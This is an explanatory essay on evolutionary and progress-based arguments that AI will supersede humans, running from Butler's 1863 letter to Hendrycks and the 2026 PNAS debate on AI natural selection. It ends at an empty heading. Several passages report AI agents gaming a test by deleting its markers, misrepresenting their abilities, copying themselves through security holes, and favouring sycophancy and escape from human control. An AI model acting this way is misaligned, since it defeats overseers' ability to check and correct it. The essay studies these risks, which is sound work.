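# Arguments from evolution and steady technological progress for the replacement of humans

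## What the argument claims and where it comes from

For more than 160 years, writers have argued in three main ways that machines will eventually take humanity's place. In the selection argument, they expect competition among machines to favour kinds that displace humans. In the species argument, they infer from the fossil record that humans will lose their place on earth to newcomers, as other species did. In the progress argument, they argue that machines will replace people because machines improve year after year while people stay much as they are. Replacement can mean either that humans lose control of the future to machines or that humans die out and machines take their place, and writers often shift from one meaning to the other.

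### From Butler to Hendrycks

The idea first appeared in print in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863. Samuel Butler, a young English author who had recently read *The Origin of Species*, signed it "Cellarius". He traced machines from the lever and the pulley to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern, and remarked that they had developed far faster than plants or animals ever had. He proposed that usefulness to people plays the role among machines that natural selection plays in nature. Watches might drive clocks to extinction, as newer animals had followed the early saurians. Butler had often heard people debate what sort of creature would succeed man as the dominant one on earth, and his answer was that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

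Butler expected people to become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people, rather than to go extinct, and thought they would probably live better that way than in their "present wild state". He argued that machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. This reason holds only while machines need people, and Butler partly saw the problem. He granted that machines might one day reproduce without help, since people were working towards that. He ends his letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

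Butler did not stick to the view. In a second letter of 1865, which the digital archive NZETC reproduces, he called it a mistake to treat machines as animals and expect them to triumph over mankind, and said they were better understood as extra limbs. He revived the case for replacement in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), but told Charles Darwin, in the letter catalogued as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, that it was an "obviously absurd theory" and that he had meant to show how easy it is to be plausible. In the preface to the second edition, included in NZETC's *Erewhon*, he describes the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, considers it debatable how seriously Butler wanted readers to take the book. The argument could be sound even if he meant it as a joke. But the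 complaint about analogy is fair, because even if machines develop somewhat as species do, the claim that they will go on to do what dominant species have done needs its own support.

Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, came closer to Darwin's mechanism than Butler, whose letter had people choosing which machines survive. Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* describes a paper Marshall gave to a Cambridge debating society around 1867, about a learning machine made of wheels and bands that might build others like itself. The descendants would vary slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest, without anyone choosing them. By 1929 the machine takeover had become a plot for pulp magazines, and S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata* presented it as the inevitable next stage of evolution.

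Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, offered the argument as a serious forecast in *Mind Children* (1988). He starts from the fact that humans inherit culture as well as genes, and that culture is now stored in libraries and computers as well as in brains. So far, culture still needs people to carry it on. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he argues, culture can continue without people, and then "our DNA will find itself out of a job" (quoted in organism.earth, *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children*). *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, also gives a version of the progress argument, that machine evolution has proceeded steadily since the industrial revolution and so "invites extrapolation" to machines with minds equal to ours.

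Moravec thought people could join the machines by becoming machines themselves. He imagined a robot surgeon that simulates a patient's brain in a computer, layer by layer, and removes the tissue as it goes, until the patient wakes in a new body. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay in The New Atlantis, objects that such a transfer could well mean the death of the self, in which case humans would still die out. Some writers hold that it would be good for machines to replace humans. The New Atlantis calls them "extinctionists", though "successionists" is the more recent term. Their claim is about values and is separate from the question of whether replacement will happen.

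The best-known short statement of the argument came from the physicist Stephen Hawking in December 2014. He said in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that full artificial intelligence would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that "Humans, who are limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded." He gave the Financial Times nearly the same sentence in an interview that the Oxford Martin School excerpted as *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*. In that interview he compared biological evolution with Moore's law, which he took to mean that computers double their speed and memory every 18 months.

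Hawking compared the speed of machine progress with that of biological evolution, but genes are a poor measure of how fast human abilities change. Moravec had already pointed out that culture finds in years what took biological evolution millions of years. A person in 2014 had much the same genes as the readers of Butler's first letter but could do a great deal that they could not, largely with the help of machines. Butler's second letter made a similar point by describing machines as extra limbs. Hawking's conclusion follows only if machines improve faster than people together with their tools and institutions, and if machines at some point stop being tools.

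Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the fullest modern version of the argument. Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development as companies and militaries under competitive pressure adopt whatever works best. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without selfish intent. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish and that humanity could lose control of its future. This is a weaker claim than Butler's, who wrote in 1863 that no truly philosophic mind could doubt the machines' eventual supremacy. Hendrycks also allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition on which selection depends.

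### Validity, soundness and natural selection

An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are all true. The argument "any machine that beats people at chess rules the world; some machines beat people at chess; so some machines rule the world" is valid but unsound, because its first premise is false. The argument "machines have improved enormously since 1863; human bodies have hardly changed; so machines will rule the world" has true premises, but its conclusion doesn't follow from them. Most statements of the case for replacement look more like the second example, so it helps to write out the missing premises before asking whether those are true. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so refuting Butler would not show that humans are safe.

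The selection argument depends on the exact meaning of "natural selection". Evolutionary biologists define it as change in a population that occurs because inherited differences affect how many copies or offspring each member leaves. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced this to three conditions, which Hendrycks applies to AI:

1. Variation: members of the population differ in their traits.
2. Inheritance: later members tend to resemble the earlier ones they come from. (Hendrycks calls this "retention", because ideas and designs can pass from one generation to the next without anything giving birth.)
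3. Differences in fitness: members with different traits leave different numbers of copies or offspring, on average. Fitness is that expected number.

Suppose one kind of program leaves two copies of itself in every round, another leaves three, and copies keep the rate of the program they came from. If the two kinds start out equally common, after ten rounds the faster kind outnumbers the slower by (3/2)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. This effect depends on every one of these conditions. With only one kind of program, there is nothing to select. If copies picked their rate at random, the faster kind would gain no lasting advantage. If both kinds left equal numbers of copies, only luck could change their proportions.

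The three conditions don't involve DNA, so people can apply them to machines. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology: browsers vary, each version builds on the last, and Chrome spread while Internet Explorer died out. In this example, browsers displaced other browsers, and nothing in the three conditions involves harm to humans. Getting from "AI systems evolve" to "AI systems displace humans" therefore requires further claims about which traits spread, what the winners take, and from whom.

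### Four outcomes

Hawking's word "superseded" could mean several things. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC for the same report that nobody can know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, sideline them or destroy them. *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, by the philosopher John Danaher, offers a way to distinguish some of these possibilities.

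Danaher defines obsolescence as the state of no longer being useful or used, measured against some goal or standard. A person can become obsolete because their abilities decline, the standard changes, or a rival improves. The last of these matters most here. Before digital computers existed, scientific and military projects employed "human computers", people who did long calculations by hand. Their job disappeared because machines raised the standard beyond what any person could match, not because they got worse at arithmetic. Danaher also distinguishes actual from merely perceived obsolescence, and narrow obsolescence, which covers a few activities, from general obsolescence, which covers nearly all of them. Narrow obsolescence has happened many times, but he doubts that general obsolescence could happen to humanity as a whole, because people keep finding new purposes and value some activities,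 such as games and friendship, for their own sake.

His analysis concerns usefulness. Replacement also raises questions of power and survival, so the debate has to keep four outcomes apart:

- **Machines surpass humans at tasks.** This happened in arithmetic and then in chess.
- **Humans lose their economic value.** Hardly anyone will pay a person for work, because machines do it better or more cheaply.
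- **Humans lose control.** Machines settle what happens to the world, and people cannot reverse it.
- **Humans die out.**

Machines can surpass humans without humans dying out, as chess shows. Machines have long beaten every human player, but Danaher notes that human tournaments remain popular and people still work hard to improve. The human computers lost their occupation but survived. People can also lose economic value without losing control. Retired people earn little or nothing by working, but they still vote and own property. Even losing control need not lead to extinction. Dogs control very little and are in no danger of dying out, and Butler imagined roughly this future for people.

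None of this rules out the worse outcomes. A population that nobody needs to pay may find it hard to hold on to power, and a population without power survives only as long as those in power allow it. But each step needs a separate cause. Danaher's reasons for doubting general obsolescence don't help much here. They suggest that people will always find something worth doing, but leave open whether people will keep the land and energy they need to do it.

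### The three arguments in numbered premises

No single author sets out all three arguments in the form below. Butler, Moravec, Hawking and Hendrycks state or assume the premises, which are arranged here so that readers can test each one separately.

**The selection argument**

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Selection among AI systems favours those that spend resources on their own spread.
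3. These systems beat humans to resources that both need.
4. Nothing stops the process.
5. Therefore AI systems will replace humans.

Humans could lose some resources and still keep control, and they could certainly stay alive. The argument is therefore valid only if premise 3 means that AI systems take so much that humans can no longer govern themselves, or can no longer live. Butler's remark about kindness also concerns premise 3, because machines that still need people would ruin themselves by starving them out. Hendrycks defends a cautious version of premises 1 and 2, and he concedes in his point about coordination that premise 4 could be false.

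**The species argument**

1. Every lineage, or line of descent, faces a constant risk that another will replace it.
2. Humans are no exception.
3. Therefore something will eventually replace humans.

Butler asked which creature would come next and assumed that one would. The New Atlantis attributes a similar thought to Moravec and his allies, for whom evolution would merely be doing to humans what it has done to so many other species. If the chance of replacement each year is a fixed number *h*, greater than zero, then the chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. This shrinks towards zero as *t* grows, so replacement becomes almost certain given enough time. The result depends on the yearly risk staying constant. If the risk fell fast enough, the chance of lasting forever could stay well above zero. The argument also doesn't establish when replacement would happen or that the successor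 would be a machine. It would apply equally to a biological successor, such as an intelligent descendant of the rat.

**The progress argument**

1. The ability of machines rises steadily.
2. The rise will continue.
3. Human ability stays where it is.
4. Whatever machines surpass, they replace.
5. Therefore machines will replace humans.

If "steadily" means by the same amount each year, the first three premises do guarantee that machines overtake people, and the number of years it takes is the size of the gap divided by the yearly gain. Moravec and Hawking both used figures for computing power, and going from computing power to ability requires a further assumption. Premise 4 has a more immediate problem. It is false as a general law about whatever machines outdo, because machines have surpassed human chess players without replacing them. A defender needs a narrower premise, for instance that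 machines will replace humans once they surpass them at everything by which humans keep control of their own affairs. That may be true, but a graph of rising machine ability cannot establish it, because it is a claim about how power changes hands.

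## Whether AI systems are subject to natural selection

The selection argument begins with the premise that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differences in fitness. These conditions apply to a population, so testing the premise requires first deciding what counts as a member. This is easy for rabbits, but for AI there are at least four candidates.

| Member of the population | What counts as a copy | What it passes on | Time for one generation |
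|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | A duplicate file, or a model that someone trains further from it | Skills and habits from training | Hours to months |
| Prompt (the standing instructions a model works under) | The same text, reused or reworded | The instructions | Seconds to minutes |
| Training recipe | A new model that developers train in the same way | Architecture, data, training tasks | Months |
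| Deployed instance (one running agent) | Another agent with the same set-up | Weights, prompt, memory, tools | Seconds upwards |

The choice affects which system counts as the fittest. A commercial model may run in millions of instances but leave no descendants, because its maker trains the next one from scratch, while a small model that anyone can download may have few users but thousands of modified descendants. The choice also affects what selection can change. Instances of one model share the same weights, so selection among them can act on their prompts and memories but not on their weights.

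In practice, few people could say which AI systems descend from which. Rana and Singh (2026) propose in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that developers of powerful agents keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools, merged models and adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a larger model). With these records, people could count copies instead of guessing how many there are.

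### Checking the conditions

Variation is the easiest condition to meet. Companies train different models and customers adapt them to different jobs. Hendrycks expects this variation to last, because specialised agents do better at their own tasks and a group of different models makes fewer errors than a single one.

AI systems also inherit traits. A computer can copy weights or a prompt almost perfectly, and even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors because developers reuse designs, data and training tasks. If anything, computers copy too accurately for natural selection to work well. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that natural selection needs faithful but imperfect copying, and that most computer viruses spread without mutating, which creates no new variation to select from. Living cells make at most about one lasting error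 per ten billion DNA letters in each generation, and those errors supply much of the variation that evolution needs. In AI, most new variation comes from people deliberately changing systems.

Differences in fitness exist too, since people copy accurate and cheap systems more than inaccurate and expensive ones. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. It requires that the trait help cause the difference in copying. Internet Explorer spread partly because Microsoft stopped users from removing it, so its success was a poor guide to its quality. An AI system installed on every new phone would spread in the same way, whatever its traits. The stricter version also requires that copying not push the trait in some direction, and AI developers violate this requirement every time they improve a model. But the conditions are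 sufficient rather than necessary, so selection may still be acting when one is violated, alongside another cause of change in the population.

So the first premise is true but weak. Hendrycks's own examples of things that meet Lewontin's conditions include musical genres, legal systems and car designs. A population would also meet them if one kind of system left 1.0001 copies for every copy its rival left, and the fitter kind would then need about 7,000 generations to double its numbers relative to the other. Hendrycks accepts that the open question is how intense the selection is. He expects it to be intense if AI systems adapt rapidly, vary widely and face hard competition. All three are plausible, but Lewontin's conditions don't imply any of them.

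### Selection against redesign

An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes a trait:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the amount of a trait that a member of the population has, and w is its fitness, defined as the number of copies it actually leaves. A bar or an E marks an average over the population, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer. Δz is the difference in the trait between a member and its own copies. The covariance term gives the effect of selection, and the term with Δz gives the effect of changes to the trait during copying, which for AI include deliberate redesign.

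For example, a population of 100 AI systems might contain 50 that are compliant, meaning that they do what their operators tell them, and 50 that are not. If each compliant system leaves 2 copies and each non-compliant one leaves 3, the next generation has 100 compliant systems out of 250, and the compliant share falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The equation gives the same answer. If compliance is scored as 1 and non-compliance as 0, the average trait is the compliant share. Average fitness is 2.5, the covariance between fitness and compliance is (0.5 × 2) − (2.5 × 0.5) = −0.25, and the change in the compliant share is −0.25/2.5 = −0.10.

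Now suppose that designers make compliant a fifth of the 150 copies of non-compliant systems. This adds 30 compliant systems, or 0.12 of the population, bringing the compliant share to 130 out of 250, or 0.52. Compliance has risen by 0.02 even though selection worked against it. Redesign can also lower compliance: if the designers had instead made a fifth of the compliant systems' copies non-compliant, perhaps while making them more useful, the share would have fallen to 0.32.

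Looking at only one generation overstates the designers' control, though. If the same copying continues and designers repair a fraction r of the non-compliant systems' copies each time, a compliant share of p becomes (2p + 3r(1 − p))/(2p + 3(1 − p)) in the next generation. The share stops changing when p = 3r. Repairing a fifth therefore holds compliance at 60 per cent indefinitely, and designers have to repair at least a third to eliminate the non-compliant systems. If they repair none, compliance drops below 2 per cent within ten generations.

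The equation is true of any population whose copies can be traced to their parents, so it can't be used to predict anything without numbers, which nobody has measured for AI. Designers can repair only the faults they find. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to test for. A system that fails once in a million tasks would probably count as compliant.

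### How Darwinian AI development is

In a 2009 book on which Boudry and Friederich rely, Godfrey-Smith treats natural selection as a matter of degree and places populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully members copy, whether some parts specialise in reproduction as egg and sperm cells do, whether small changes in design bring small changes in fitness, and how much success depends on a member's own features. Paradigm cases, such as most animals, have plenty of variation, faithful copying and a fairly smooth path from one design to a slightly better one. Marginal cases have only some of these features. Empires, for example, grow at one another's expense but have no clear moment of reproduction.

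Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from a paradigm case of natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent merge as well as branch, while those of most animals only branch. Developers can also replace a whole design at once, whereas living things mostly change in small steps. The most important difference, in their view, is that developers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, as aircraft designers do because they know aerodynamics. They note that the same would hold if AI systems did the redesigning.

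Borrowing seems the weakest of these grounds. Bacteria swap genes across species, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and antibiotics still select very effectively for resistant ones. Borrowing mostly lets a useful trait spread without its original carrier spreading too. Large leaps change which designs are available, but customers still choose among them. Foresight matters more because it gives the redesign term in Price's equation a direction. How much it matters depends on how well developers can predict the results of their changes. Boudry and Friederich call developers' understanding far from perfect. Hendrycks goes further, saying that the makers of today's leading models don't fully know what a model will be able to do until it does it.

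Forms of AI development also differ in how close they are to the paradigm case of natural selection. The large models that companies build every few months are a marginal case because they are few, expensive and heavily designed. Prompts are closer to the paradigm. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes how developers already improve prompts, and sometimes whole models, through repeated rounds of variation and selection. People still set the tests and control the copying in this process. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Müller and his co-authors call this a "breeder" scenario, as opposed to an "ecosystem" scenario in which selection arises from an open environment.

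Rana and Singh offer a checklist for roughly measuring how far a system has moved towards the paradigm. They ask whether it can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist and pass to later versions, whether it can rewrite or retrain itself, whether rewards or market success determine which versions survive, and whether it can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud computers or robots. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting security holes in the host computer. They grant that this self-copying is not yet a result of evolution.

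### A market of twenty agents

Until recently nearly all of this debate was theoretical. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small population designed to meet Lewontin's conditions. Its 20 agents all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it and picked one of the five most profitable survivors as a parent. The language model then rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation" to make a new agent.

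The researchers ran two markets. In one, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent needed to be right four times out of five to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token (a word fragment) of output cost 1 unit. The agents at first used about 309 tokens per problem, so a typical agent lost about 209 units a round and could last about five rounds. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew the rules, and the agents got no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have been scheming to survive.

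Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent where errors cost money, and fell from 37 to 10 per cent where tokens did. Token use rose from 312 to 443 in the first market and fell from 309 to 160 in the second. The surviving prompts in the error market told the agent to work step by step and check its calculations, while one in the token market began "You are a silent calculator". A language model does long arithmetic better if it writes out its working, and across all 1,751 agents the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Accuracy fell in the token market, although no rule penalised it, because selection for one trait also changes the traits correlated with it.

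Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version without money. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but the researchers can't rule out that rewriting itself tends to make prompts longer and more careful. In Price's terms, that would be a change during copying, not an effect of selection. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the error market, at 94 per cent, than in the neutral version, but token use was not. The researchers therefore attribute three of the four changes to selection and leave the error market's rise in token use unexplained.

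The neutral version makes the token market result look stronger, because if rewriting pushes accuracy upwards, selection had to overcome that push to bring accuracy down to 10 per cent. The family trees are also evidence of strong selection in the token market. In eight of its ten runs every surviving agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. In the error market an average of 5.1 founding lineages survived, not many fewer than the 6.7 in the neutral version. Lewontin's conditions held in both markets, but selection was much harsher in the token market.

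This is good evidence that selection can quickly change how a population of AI agents behaves without any agent intending it, but not that such selection is happening outside the laboratory, because the researchers supplied the deaths, copying and variation themselves. The model's weights never changed, so selection could only bring out or suppress abilities it already had. The agents didn't trade, communicate or compete with people. The token market paid in full for wrong answers, and few customers would keep doing that if they could check the answers. Pilgrim and colleagues expect the danger to be greater in work that people can't or don't check. They adjusted some of the settings in a pilot, then used one model and one kind of task. Other researchers have yet to try the experiment with different models, tasks or settings.

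### Speed and direction

Butler and Hawking both emphasized how fast machines change compared with living things. Hendrycks writes that biological selection often needs hundreds or thousands of years to alter a population visibly, but several generations of AI could fit into a few minutes. In a release about the work of Müller and his co-authors, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research attributes the expected speed instead to AI systems' ability to pass on what they have learned and improve by design, whereas organisms wait for useful mutations.

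Short generations and better ways of improving are separate advantages. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, isolate the second with a mathematical model that counts generations and ignores how long each one lasts. Each member of a population chooses between two actions. One succeeds with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, and the outcome is the same for everyone in that generation. Only those who chose the successful action reproduce, leaving m offspring each. If a fraction f of a lineage chooses the first action, its expected growth rate (in logarithms) is

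log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is greatest when f equals p. A lineage that always made the likelier choice would die out the first time that choice failed, so it does better to spread its bets. Lo and Zhao then change p from 0.40 to 0.60. One member in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way and the rest are still at 0.40. They compare three ways of catching up:

- **Darwinian:** behaviour never changes within a lineage. The population improves only as the rare well-adapted lineage outgrows the other.
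- **Lamarckian:** members of the badly adapted lineage also learn, and pass on what they learn. Each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap.
- **Agent-directed:** the badly adapted lineage first generates variants of its own behaviour, keeps the best, and then learns as before. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half.

Lo and Zhao measure how many generations it takes to eliminate 99 per cent of the loss in growth caused by bad behaviour. The Darwinian population needs about 145 generations, the Lamarckian one 22, and the agent-directed one 6.2 with a single variant per generation. Using ten variants per generation reduces this only to 3.9.

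Lo and Zhao prove that this ranking holds in the long run if learning closes more than 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap per generation, where Δ is the growth advantage of the well-adapted lineage. In their example Δ is about 0.081 and the threshold is 7.8 per cent, so their learning rate of 10 per cent is only slightly above it. The Darwinian figure also depends heavily on the starting point. With that advantage, a lineage that begins as one in 10,000 needs about 114 generations to become half of the population. The model also leaves out mutation, so the Darwinian population could never adapt if nobody had the right behaviour to begin with.

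Generation length multiplies the difference. At 25 years each, 145 human generations take about 3,600 years. A program that rewrites prompts once a minute gets through 145 generations in under two and a half hours, though a new flagship model still takes months. Machines can certainly change faster than human genes do. Human culture, which Hawking's comparison left out, belongs with the Lamarckian and agent-directed cases, so machines must have a smaller lead over it.

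The results also count against using the speed of AI progress as evidence for natural selection. In the model, selection matters less as learning makes the two lineages more alike, and the long-run pace of the faster populations depends only on learning and search. If AI systems improve quickly because engineers, or the systems themselves, redesign them well, the speed of improvement is not a measure of how strong selection is.

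The speed of change also doesn't determine its direction. Lo and Zhao consider an agent-directed lineage in which an evaluator scores variants against the wrong target. The lineage approaches that target just as fast as it would have approached the right one, and generating more variants only gets it there sooner. They give a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which AI agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. One descendant earned a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by deleting the markers the test relied on.

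In the model, natural selection eventually repairs the damage because the small lineage with the right behaviour keeps growing faster. This can take a very long time if the evaluator is only slightly wrong. With a target of 0.55 where 0.60 is best, the advantage is so small that a lineage starting at one in 10,000 would need about 1,800 generations to reach half of the population. This counts as a repair only because Lo and Zhao define the right behaviour as whatever leaves the most offspring. People want other things from AI systems, such as compliance. In the example of the 100 systems, the non-compliant ones left more copies, so selection alone would have moved the population further from what people wanted.

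## What selection favours when people control the copying

The second premise of the selection argument is that selection favours AI systems that spend resources on their own spread. The number of copies made of each system depends on whoever does the copying, and so far people do nearly all of it. Few people want a machine that disobeys them, but Hendrycks thinks competition will lead people to copy such machines anyway.

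### From competition to selfish systems

Hendrycks starts with the buyers of AI, imagining a company that checks its AI agent's work carefully at first. After a long run without mistakes, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them. Later it gives the agent a vague task, such as planning a new campaign based on past successes, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to delegate lose out to those that do, so at this stage people hand over decisions without any machine having tried to take them. He expects the same pressure to delegate among rival states.

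Some companies set weaker limits than others on what an agent may do to achieve its goal. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when nobody would notice. Over many tasks it should do better, so other companies copy it. He applies the same reasoning to deceiving people, gaining power and avoiding shutdown, which all help an agent achieve its goals. One careful developer can't solve the problem, because somebody else will build an agent with weaker limits that outcompetes theirs.

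Finally, AI systems take over the development of their successors. People then lose influence over the next generation, and the systems least constrained by their programmers improve fastest and depart furthest from what the programmers intended. In slides, Hendrycks (2024) calls some misalignment (a mismatch between a system's aims and people's) "inevitable given natural selection".

The step about weaker limits is less secure than it looks, because an extra option helps an agent only if the gains from using it outweigh the losses. Hendrycks allows for this by having his agent weigh fines against profits. If a crime earns 1 million and the fine is 20 million, the crime is profitable on average only when the chance of getting caught is below 5 per cent. Whether law-breaking agents spread therefore depends on how well inspectors and courts enforce the law, and where they enforce it well, competition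 favours agents that obey it. This reply is weaker for armies, since no court can reliably punish a state that loosens the limits on its weapons.

Natural selection sometimes produces altruism, so Hendrycks also has to explain why it wouldn't do so here. Biologists explain altruism mainly through kinship and reciprocity. A worker ant that helps its mother breed, for example, also spreads the genes they share. Under reciprocity, an animal that helps others gets help back, either from the one it helped or from others because of its reputation. As Boudry and Friederich summarise his view, neither kinship nor reciprocity is likely to make AI systems altruistic once they surpass people at every kind of thinking.

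Kinship would lead copies of one model to help each other rather than people, because the copies are about as closely related as anything can be. Reciprocity works only while people have something to offer, and the kindness of Butler's machines depended on the same condition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) argues that consulting people would only slow AI systems down, so the systems would have no more reason to cooperate with people than people have to cooperate with gorillas. Today's AI systems still need people to build their chips and pay for their electricity, so this part of the argument is about a later stage.

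### Dogs and docility

Dogs aren't close kin of people either, and they are helpful largely because people bred from the helpful ones. Boudry and Friederich base their reply on cases like this, which they call domestication. A breeder may let only a few animals from each generation reproduce, so competition is fierce, but the winners are the animals that please the breeder. Such breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, as competition among wolves does, but it can favour docility and obedience because the breeder can plan ahead and choose those traits. Boudry and Friederich conclude that even a ruthless market need not produce AI systems that seek dominance.

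In an article for Human Progress, Boudry argues that AI is still thoroughly domesticated. People decided what to build and release; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by itself after beating other models in the wild. Customers want friendly and accurate assistants, and a company whose chatbot encourages someone to commit suicide will rush to correct it.

Boudry and Friederich also object to an ambiguity in the word "selfish". Biologists call genes selfish because selection favours whichever genes get copied, whatever their effect on anything else. A gene that makes dogs gentle is as selfish as any other in this sense, but the dogs really are gentle, and the gene spread because breeders kept choosing dogs that were. In the same way, the weights of an obliging AI model might spread to millions of computers without the model ever putting itself before its users. When people do the copying, information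 may be most likely to spread if it serves them.

This defeats the second premise as a general law, but it does not establish that people will choose well. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a preprint whose argument follows Boudry and Friederich's, describes AI as selected for submissiveness to the point of sycophancy. It warns that chatbots agree with people who have delusions and make the delusions worse, in some cases leading to psychosis or suicide. Users reward the answer that pleases them now, which may not be the one they would want on reflection.

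Pilgrim and colleagues review several experiments with competing AI agents, which suggest that the direction of selection varies. Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions as they went. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. El and Zou trained models to compete for an audience's approval, and harmful behaviour increased. Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a donation game for ten generations, with the top half surviving each time and advising the newcomers. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, those built on GPT-4o became less so, and Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable increase.

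The first two results support Hendrycks's claim that deception and other bad behaviour can win in competition, even when success depends on someone's approval. But those agents changed through self-revision or training, not because some left more copies than others. The donation game did include selection, and similar rules led to opposite outcomes with different models. However, Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the way agents wrote new strategies caused the changes. Competition alone evidently doesn't determine whether agents become more or less cooperative.

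The market experiment raises a different worry for Boudry and Friederich's view. In the market that charged for tokens, the surviving agents gave cheap answers that were mostly wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues compare this to selfish behaviour in Hendrycks's sense, but point out that no agent was pursuing its own interest. They list Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao among those warning about uncontrolled AI evolution. Ramsey and Tao make a similar claim in the title of their 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous". The token market was a breeder scenario, because the researchers set the rules for every copy, but accuracy still collapsed. Domestication protects people only against traits that the breeders notice and care about.

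### Livestock and cleverness

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry answered Boudry and Friederich in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026). Boudry responded in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and in a longer essay, which he condensed into a letter that PNAS printed in July with the three authors' reply. Both sides distinguish selection by people (the breeder scenario) from selection in an open environment (the ecosystem scenario), and both think the debate pays too much attention to the point at which AI matches human intelligence. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also accept that catastrophe is less likely while people keep a breeder's control, but they doubt that people will keep it.

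Their main reason is a difference between AI and livestock, illustrated by a diagram in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Farmers bred animals for traits, such as better milk, that didn't affect whether farmers could control the animals' reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive ability. People control other species largely because they are cleverer, so each improvement in AI reduces that advantage.

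Dogs don't fit this contrast well, since people bred them for tameness. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research itself notes that thousands of years of breeding have made domesticated species easier to control. Breeders can select for controllability directly if they can recognise it. When a vicious dog bites, for example, they can stop breeding from it. But developers may be unable to tell whether a clever enough AI system is controllable or only appears to be.

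Boudry responds that people have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and the programs now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance has to come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs do show that ability can grow enormously without any drive to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, and playing better gives it no new way to mislead its operators or copy itself to another computer. An agent that writes software and sends emails becomes more able to mislead its operators or copy itself as it gets better at its job. The argument in PNAS also doesn't depend on desire. The Centre's release points out that the rabies virus manipulates its mammalian hosts without any intelligence.

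In their reply to Boudry's letter, Müller and colleagues return to the difficulty of judging complex systems by behaviour alone. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, developers who test it on 100,000 tasks have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the failure. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that until recently all breeders chose dogs by looks and behaviour, with no idea of the underlying genetics. This is true, but breeders' mistakes were usually local, whereas a flawed model might reach a million homes on the same morning.

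### Many breeders and machine breeders

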